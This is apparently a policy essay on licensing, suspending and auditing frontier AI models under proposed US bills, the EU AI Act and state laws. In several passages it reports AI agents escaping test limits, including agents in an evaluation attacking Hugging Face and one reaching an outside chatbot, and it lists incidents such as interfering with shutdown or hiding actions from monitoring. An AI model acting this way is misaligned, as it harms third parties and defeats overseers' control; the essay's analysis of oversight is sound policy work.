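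By this standard, a minor incident on 20 September might count for more than its effects alone would justify. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The incident did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but it happened two months later, when OpenAI had every reason to check its barriers. To its credit, OpenAI stopped the run and published an account within days. An authority might reasonably come away with more trust in OpenAI's reports but less in its ability to contain its agents.

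The number of incidents also means little unless the authority knows how much activity produced them. Suppose one developer has three escapes in a million hours of agent testing, and another has one in 100,000 hours. The second has fewer incidents but more than three times the rate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's April 2026 rules for driverless cars require companies to report how many miles their vehicles travel, as well as more about their collisions. An AI authority would need similar reports, and it would have to compare similar kinds of activity, because an hour of hacking practice is much riskier than an hour of answering email.

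### Encouraging companies to report

A rule that refused licences to companies with incidents would fall hardest on those that reported them. Suppose an honest report leads to a three-month delay that costs the company $300 million, and outsiders would discover a concealed incident one time in four. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $1.2 billion for reporting to be the less expensive choice. If the law instead limited the consequences of a prompt report to a one-month repair costing $100 million, a concealment penalty of just over $400 million would be enough.

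A fine the size of Cruise's would make no difference in either case, but losing permits, as Cruise did, might. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for its timely internal investigation and its offer to cooperate after the false report, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Rewarding a company for correcting a lie is reasonable, but if the reward is almost as large as the one for telling the truth at the start, the company has little reason not to lie first and cooperate if someone finds out.

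Aviation has a better arrangement for smaller mistakes. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. It can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

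An AI law could copy the main idea but not all the details. If it excluded accidents, it would leave out the reports that officials most need. The exclusion makes sense in aviation because investigators will hear about a crash anyway. A break-in at a real company is closer to an accident than to a near miss, but nobody outside the developer may know who was responsible. Anonymity would also work badly. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so people in the industry could often guess which developer had filed a report.

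It would be more practical to bar the authority from treating an unintentional incident as a conduct ground for refusal if the company reported it within, say, ten days of discovering it. The authority could still refuse the model on a product ground if the report showed that the model was dangerous, and it could order the company to repair its test environment. A company that concealed an incident, lied about it or let the same thing happen repeatedly would lose this protection.

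Critics could object that this lets a careless company erase its record by filing reports. Part of the answer is that repeated incidents would lose protection, and officials would know about each failure and could inspect the company more often. Victims should also keep their right to sue. Some injustice would remain, because a company whose carelessness did real damage could still get its next licence on time. That is probably worth accepting if the authority would otherwise never hear about half the incidents.

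Congress has paid more attention to making companies report. Mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals in early December 2026, according to the Associated Press. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents, although her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats also planned to investigate how AI companies disclose such incidents. A legal duty to report penalizes concealment, but it doesn't reduce the harm a company may suffer by disclosing an incident. It works best for incidents that somebody else is likely to discover, like the one at Hugging Face. When a breach is recorded only in the developer's own logs, protecting the company that reports it may matter more than the size of the penalty.

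### Companies with no record

A new company has had no incidents, but it has also had no chance to show that it can avoid them. A regulator would have to decide how far to rank it below a company with a good record and above one with a bad record.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 20% chance. An authority that knows nothing else about a new company should estimate its risk at 12.5%. The table shows how the estimate changes with five years of history.

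| What the authority knows | Estimated chance of a serious incident next year |
|---|---|
| New company, no history | 12.5% |
| Five years without an incident | 9.5% |
| Five years without a *reported* incident, if careless companies hide half of theirs | 11.5% |
| An incident in one of the five years | 15% |

With these invented numbers, five clean years improve the estimate by only three percentage points, or by one if careless companies conceal half their incidents. A company with one incident is only slightly riskier than a newcomer, so refusing it while approving the newcomer without further questions would make little sense, especially if the older company had reported its incident promptly and could show what it had fixed. The differences would be larger if careless companies were much worse than careful ones, but nobody has enough history with frontier models to know whether they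 are.

Refusing all newcomers would be worse still. They could never build a record, and the authority would protect the established developers, including those responsible for the incidents of 2026. New York's clause on "experience" carries some of this risk, because an official could read it as a reason to prefer companies already in the market.

When a new AI company has little record of its own, the authority can look at its founders, who have often held senior jobs at older AI companies. But a large laboratory's record is weak evidence about any one person who worked there, and the founders may have left because they objected to how it handled safety.

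The British call for evidence also suggests ways to assess a company that has yet to operate. An applicant might submit a written safety management system that states who is responsible for what and how competent they must be. It would also need enough money to keep its software secure, respond to regulators and pay penalties or compensation, although insurance or a bank facility might replace cash. An applicant can easily buy a well-written document from a consultant, so an AI authority should also test whether the staff can follow it. It could simulate a model's escape without warning and time how long the company took to notice, stop the model and inform the authority.

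## Conditions, suspension and withdrawal

An authority can usually approve a model only for certain customers, with certain functions or for a limited time, rather than approve it outright or refuse it. It can also withdraw permission later. These limits help only if the company can comply with them and officials can check them, so the authority should define in the licence what counts as breaking each one.

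### Conditions an authority can attach

Releasing a model in stages produces evidence that testing can't. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 sessions. Testers who run 500 sessions will almost certainly miss it. A thousand early customers who each run ten sessions a day would produce 300,000 sessions in a month, with a 95% chance of at least one failure. Staged release is less likely to reveal deliberate misuse, because the first thousand customers probably include few criminals. A company would clearly break a staged-release condition by opening the second stage before the authority agreed. It could also defeat the condition's purpose by letting one early customer resell access to a million people.

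An authority can also limit a model, or its most dangerous functions, to approved customers, as OpenAI did voluntarily with GPT-6 Astra. Selling to anyone else would be a breach. When an approved customer secretly shares its password, the company is at fault only if the company's checks were careless. The company must also be able to tell which users are eligible. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of its Fable 5 model because it couldn't reliably check which of them were foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

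If a license requires a company to keep a function disabled, switching it back on is an obvious breach. A breach is harder to define when the company relies on the model to refuse requests, because somebody will eventually get past its refusals. If every such success counted as a breach, no company could comply. A better condition would set a minimum refusal rate, such as 99% of forbidden requests in a monthly test designed by officials.

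Monitoring conditions require a company to keep logs, watch for misuse and report serious incidents by a deadline. Turning off the logs, reporting late or giving a false account would each be a breach. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives set different deadlines. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a developer 72 hours to report once it has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow 15 days from when a company becomes aware of an incident. The FRONTIER Act's wording is better, because a company couldn't put off its report by leaving an investigation unfinished.

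A time limit on a permission makes the company reapply, so the authority can consider what it has learned since the first approval. Offering the model after the permission expires would be a breach, and the penalty has to be large enough for the company to notice. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers renew a registration every year, but the fine for running a model without one would be $10,000 a day, about $3.7 million a year. The rule applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the fine would hardly affect them. A licensing law should also let a company that reapplies on time keep operating until it gets an answer. Otherwise, a delay by the authority could shut down a model that hospitals depend on.

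The authority may also require fresh approval after a major update. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report, though not new permission, after a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature. This definition could miss retraining that makes a model more capable but leaves its deployment unchanged, unless officials treat the result as a new model. A company could also avoid the need for fresh approval by dividing a major update into several small ones. To prevent this, officials should compare each version with the last one they approved rather than the one immediately before it.

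### From a breach to suspension or revocation

Suppose a company is allowed to offer a model's hacking functions only to 200 approved security firms, and officials hear that strangers are using them. This report triggers an investigation. To gather evidence, the officials ask for the access logs and try to use the functions themselves without approval. If they succeed, they issue an order that names the model, states what the company must stop doing, and gives the reasons. They should choose the mildest measure that would work, which here is probably to switch off the hacking functions and leave the rest of the model running.

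How long compliance takes depends on who relies on the model. A company can block a stolen account in minutes, but a hospital may need weeks to replace the software it uses. The AI Kill Switch Act lists measures short of a shutdown, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, so it couldn't destroy evidence by deleting the model.

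A suspension should also include a way for the company to have it lifted. In this example, the company might replace its login system and ask officials to repeat their test. If the officials can no longer get in, they lift the order.

The authority revokes a licence when the problem cannot be fixed or when it no longer trusts the company to fix it, perhaps because the company has forged its logs. The company can apply again, but it has to prove its case from the beginning.

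The FRONTIER Act's detailed rules on revocation concern auditors. The Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation. Officials would have to revoke the organisation's licence if it lost its independence, used obsolete methods or had verified models with inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. In the last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This defence is sensible because an auditor that found a serious fault would otherwise have a reason to hide it.

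### Why emergency orders need less proof and a shorter life

In an emergency, officials can't wait for the evidence they would need to revoke a licence. As with pausing an application, they should suspend a model if the probability that it is dangerous is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*), where *D* is now the loss from stopping a safe model and *L* is the loss from leaving a dangerous one running. A shorter suspension has a smaller *D*, so weaker evidence can justify it.

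Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm, and stopping a safe one costs $20 million a day.

| Length of the order (invented numbers) | Cost if the model is safe | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | $0.9 billion | 8% |
| One year | $7.3 billion | 42% |
| Permanent, for a model with two useful years left | $14.6 billion | 59% |

The 8% figure depends on officials using the 45 days to find out whether the danger is real, and extending the order if it is. If they learn nothing, a short order only postpones the harm. An emergency order should therefore expire unless officials produce better evidence, because otherwise a model could be kept off the market permanently over an 8% chance that it is dangerous.

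### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers wouldn't need permission beforehand.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The word "imminent" may add little, because the bill defines it as "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A judge might still expect the harm to be near.

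The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

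The deadlines are tight for the government. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, and a second order on the same matter would need materially different facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer with a safe model might lose 45 days of sales before it could sue.

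The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or make it apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. Each order would state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by moving the model to a new company, as banned bus operators did with their buses.

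The bill wouldn't let the Secretary suspend a model for its developer's misconduct alone. A developer that knowingly published false test results could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the Secretary couldn't suspend its models unless they also presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an auditor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who would then consider an emergency order.

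Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring give June, which is less reliable and probably refers to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. On 19 November Trahan summarised a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not published its text a week later.

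### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. It would also require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular accounts and shut the whole system down in case they are ordered to do so.

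The bill covers a company if it offers a system to others, earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year, and developed it with computing that cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computation before the law applies, whereas a threshold set as a fixed number of operations would become cheaper to reach. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly update the bill requires to the definitions of covered companies and systems.

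The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had already occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow action based on a prediction. Covered incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

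A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so one that officials wrote in a day, with little evidence, could last for years unless the Secretary or a court ended it. A limit like the FRONTIER Act's 45 days would improve the bill considerably.

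Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from the system each day. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from a system would take in about $55 million a day, and could afford to pay the penalty and keep running the system. The Attorney General could then ask a court to make the company obey. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is lower, at $10 million per violation per day, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

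The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who had just won a place in the Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has similar legal powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale ones, though companies don't need approval under the Act before selling a general-purpose model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these duties.

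Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company is complying if its answers don't provide enough information. The Commission can request access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is also meant to deal with copies that customers already have, which is hardly possible for downloaded weights. Although these are called requests, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could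 be fined up to €600 million.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't make clear how much evidence the Commission needs to request a recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't apply this test to a recall, although a recall is more drastic, and requires only that any request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect the evidence for a recall to be at least as strong as the evidence for risk-reduction measures.

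The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is much like adding conditions to a licence, except that the model is already on sale.

Article 93 of the AI Act doesn't provide for emergency orders. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft procedural rules that would have let the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding if there was an urgent risk of serious damage. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the industry group CCIA Europe cited this power when it argued that the rules had to stay within the Act's remit. A company facing such an order would probably make the same argument in court.

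| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, also a serious and substantiated concern |
| How long a measure lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit in the bill | No limit in Article 93 |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
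| Status in early December 2026 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee | In force |

### The Hugging Face breach under the Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But if the bill had been law, it probably wouldn't have applied to that attack.

OpenAI would first have to be a covered company. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Both presumably cost more than $100 million in computing. But a covered company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the individual model, the unreleased one meets neither requirement. Sol probably fails the revenue requirement, because it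 can't have earned anything in the year before it went on sale.

The government could reply that OpenAI's models should count together, or that a company covered because of one product must be able to shut down all its large systems. The bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives this argument some support. The Secretary could also settle the matter by changing the definition of a covered company.

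The exclusion for testing would be harder to overcome. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended, which would otherwise make this a loss of control. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. The government might argue that the attack was no longer red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say its evaluation remained a structured test after the agents escaped. The Secretary couldn't change this exclusion through the bill's yearly updates, because they don't extend to the definition of an incident.

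If the exclusion applied, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the attack, and the Secretary couldn't have issued an emergency order. If it didn't, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it linked the attack to its agents. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI made that link, so an emergency order would have come too late to stop it, but the order could have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests until it had repaired its barriers.

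Congress has good reason to exclude tests, because developers need to see models misbehave in safe conditions. It could keep most of the exclusion and still cover the Hugging Face attack by not excluding tests that affect people who haven't agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident no later than 72 hours after 20 July. The bill treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, has no general exception for testing, and covers internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, also concludes that a model's escape from its test environment would count. But the attack itself fell far below the bill's threshold, so the Commerce Secretary could have suspended the models only by finding that they might soon cause a far worse disaster.

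The same dispute about testing is already under way in Europe. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

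The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, which could let it fine the companies even if the models were not yet on sale.

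## Who decides, and how a refusal is reviewed

The American proposals differ on whether the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new department should have the power to stop a model. Whoever decides may also have to defend the decision before a judge.

### Choosing the authority

The licensing authority has to understand what a model can do, resist pressure from companies and politicians, and see classified intelligence. Each of the usual candidates has a weakness.

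| Body | Expertise | Independence | Access to secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce department | Knows the industry and technical standards, but needs help with weapons | Weak, because it also promotes business | Some, mostly through other agencies |
| Security agency | Strong on hacking and espionage | Little commercial pressure, but may want the models for its own use | The best |
| Energy department | Strong on nuclear weapons | Fairly good, although its laboratories also use AI | Good |
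| New agency | None until it hires people | Potentially the best | None until its staff have security clearance |
| Private auditors | Can hire specialists quickly | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Usually none |

A commerce department is an awkward choice for refusing permission to deploy an AI system, because it exists largely to help companies sell more. The United States had this problem with nuclear power when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

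Security agencies have a different conflict of interest. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular operating system, a licensing authority should want the manufacturer to fix it, while a spy agency may prefer to keep it secret and use it. Governments also buy AI models, so a department in a contract dispute with a developer could use the developer's next license application as leverage.

The Energy Department is a plausible licensing authority because its laboratories design nuclear weapons. Their scientists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, and many already work with classified information. Their weapons expertise is less useful for judging whether a model will escape its developer's control.

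Congress could give a new agency a single task and its own budget, but the agency would start with no staff. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments urgently build regulatory capacity. Building it will be slow while AI companies compete for the same engineers and can pay them far more.

The best arrangement probably separates testing from deciding. The Energy Department could test for nuclear risks and a security agency for hacking, and both could send written assessments to an independent authority, which would decide. If the authority approved a model against a tester's advice, it would have to explain why to a congressional committee. This would let the government use the experts it already has without leaving the decision to a department that promotes the industry or wants to use the models itself.

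### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

An authority with too few experts may let the applicant's own staff do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with aircraft through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. Some of the manufacturer's employees examine parts of the design on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. These engineers know the aircraft best, and the agency would need many more people to repeat their work.

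*Certified Safe* describes the FAA's certification process as remarkably successful. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But that figure excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing's staff had done part of the certification work.

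MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. But the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, World of Aviation reports, and its office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees.

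Officials could follow the FAA's process and still approve a Boeing aircraft without understanding one of its most dangerous parts. Better enforcement alone might therefore not have fixed the problem.

According to Business Jet Traveler, a House committee found that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. The employee didn't relay them to the agency, and Boeing didn't change the design enough.

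Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases alleging, among other things, that it had put undue pressure on these employees (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). A law passed in 2020 allows larger penalties. But the crashes cost Boeing billions (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). If the prospect of losing that much didn't make the company careful enough, a larger fine for pressuring staff probably wouldn't have either.

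Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was using those tests to decide whether the aircraft could fly again.

An AI authority could lose track of a model in the same way. A developer's testers might check thoroughly whether the model helps with weapons, but describe a new kind of long-term memory as a minor change, so officials never ask what the memory allows the model to do. The authority should therefore decide for itself what is new about each model and test those parts itself. Any employee who tests on its behalf should report concerns to the authority and the employer at the same time, as the FDA requires of consultants at drug companies it no longer trusts. The employer should also need the authority's consent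 to dismiss that person.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

Two states have turned to private auditors, who can be more independent than a developer's employees and may know more than the state's officials. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The audits cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year and publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks.

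The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains some good protections for audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read documents on site and take no notes.

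But the developer still chooses the auditor. Suppose there are five qualified firms, and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a given weakness. If the developer picks one at random, the chance that the weakness is missed is 20%. If the developer can find out beforehand which firms would overlook it, the chance rises to 67%, because only one of the five has to do so. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, which would also give them less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

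The audit is also limited to one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, public reports and false statements. It doesn't cover the duty to report incidents within 72 hours, which is in another section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

An auditor reviewing a developer's framework checks only whether the developer did what it promised, not whether the promise was good enough, so a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of wording in existing frameworks that nobody could meaningfully audit. A developer that wrote this would keep its promise whether or not it consulted an outside expert.

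State officials receive the auditor's report only after the developer has removed trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, so they may know less than the auditor. A bad report wouldn't stop the developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the larger amount is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered.

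California's two laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 2028 the agency must also have a procedure for suspending auditors that hide conflicts of interest or fail to follow proper standards. A January version, summarised in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state AI commission, but the final law does not. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to undergo an audit to build or release a system.

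A developer might still pay for a voluntary audit because it fears a lawsuit. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the identified standards is relevant evidence in a case about harm from an AI system. A developer could use it to argue that it had taken due care, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The law is therefore more useful against ordinary harms than against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

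The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before offering or carrying out certain AI audits, and the state can remove those that break the rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration will therefore work partly as a licence for auditors, although developers in the state don't need a licence to release a model. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records that state officials expected a 2025 version of the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

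Under the final version of AB 1405, an auditor can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The draft was better on this point, because an auditor who hopes to join a company soon after the audit has a reason to audit it leniently.

### What makes a refusal lawful

Neither state lets an auditor or an official refuse permission. A law that allowed refusals would also need to give applicants a fair way to contest them.

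A licensing law would have to explicitly grant the power to refuse. Without such a grant, an official could still telephone a developer and ask it to hold back a model. The developer might agree because it fears losing government contracts, and no judge would then consider whether the request was lawful. The official could ask for more next time, since nobody would have established a limit.

The authority should publish its criteria before anyone applies. Otherwise developers can't design their tests to meet them, and officials can invent a reason for refusal once they know who the applicant is. Secrecy can also favour some applicants over others. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the voluntary review the Trump administration set up in 2026, selected companies saw the rules in advance while smaller and open-source developers mostly did not.

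Published criteria can still be too vague to help. Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better to new technology. An authority that relies on principles could make its decisions more predictable by publishing past ones, with secrets removed.

Without a deadline, officials can block a model by never answering, and the developer has no decision to appeal. If officials miss the deadline, their silence should count as a refusal that the developer can take to court immediately, whereas under the drug law of 1938 silence counted as consent. Officials should be able to pause the deadline only by asking a specific written question, and only until the developer answers it, because otherwise they could delay a decision indefinitely.

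Officials should also have to give written reasons. In its letter to Oklo, the NRC explained which analyses were missing from the company's application, so Oklo knew what a new application would need. A developer told only that it had been refused would have to guess what to fix, and a judge couldn't tell whether officials had refused because they were worried about cyberattacks or because they disliked the chief executive. Writing down the reasons may also change the decision, if an official looks for a test result that supports a refusal and finds none.

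A hearing gives the developer a chance to correct mistakes of fact. The testers may have used a version of the model without its safeguards, or mistaken an error in their own software for an attack by the model. The developer's engineers might clear this up in an afternoon, but only if they can see the evidence and question the testers. The FDA pauses its review of a suspect company's drugs without a hearing, which is tolerable if the pause is short. The developer should get a hearing before a final refusal, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

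An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the decision. Romney's bill lets developers appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who may have discussed the refusal with the Under Secretary beforehand, so a court would be a better choice. American judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but on technical questions they usually ask only whether officials considered the evidence and explained their decision sensibly. That is reasonable, since few judges could assess a model's hacking capabilities, but it means a developer with the better technical argument may lose.

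A developer that wins its appeal may still lose much of the model's revenue to the delay. If a model would earn $200 million a month for 18 months before a better one replaced it, a successful appeal that took a year would reduce its revenue from $3.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The law could require the court to hear such cases within weeks. It shouldn't suspend the refusal automatically during the appeal, because a developer could use the time to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall. A judge might instead allow the developer to serve a few approved customers while the case continued.

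### Evidence the developer may not see

These safeguards work less well when the evidence is secret. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign government has copied a developer's weights, and the authority might then refuse to license the developer's next model because the developer's security is poor. Telling the developer how the agency found out could put a spy in danger.

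An American judge can sometimes read classified evidence in private while the company sees only the unclassified part. The judge may notice that a document doesn't support the government's claim, but nobody from the company is there to suggest another explanation. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the person affected. This is fairer, although special advocates generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. If the stolen file was an obsolete model that the developer had left on an old server, the developer's engineers could recognise the mistake at once, but the advocate might not think of it.

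Officials can solve part of this problem by giving the developer a summary of the evidence. They could say, for example, that someone copied its weights in March, which reveals much less than the spy's report but lets the developer search its logs. A licensing law could require a summary detailed enough for the developer to answer, and forbid a permanent refusal that depends on evidence the developer has had no chance to rebut. If officials couldn't safely disclose even a summary, they could issue a short-term emergency order and use the time to look for evidence they could disclose.

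Much of the evidence needn't be kept secret from the developer. If testers find prompts that make a model design a weapon, publishing them would help criminals, but the developer already has the model and needs the prompts to fix it. Officials can show the prompts to the developer's employees who have security clearance. A large developer may have many such employees and a start-up none, so the authority should offer to clear a few people at a start-up before it applies.

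### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Critics of licensing argue that a system like this would help established companies keep out new ones. The cost of applying is one reason, but delay could do more damage. A $5 million application adds only 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. A start-up with enough cash for nine months, however, might not survive a six-month review even if applying were free, while a large company could live on the income from its older models.

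Large companies can also influence the rules. SB 813 requires the state's working groups on audit standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the subject well, but they may recommend tests that their employers already pass.

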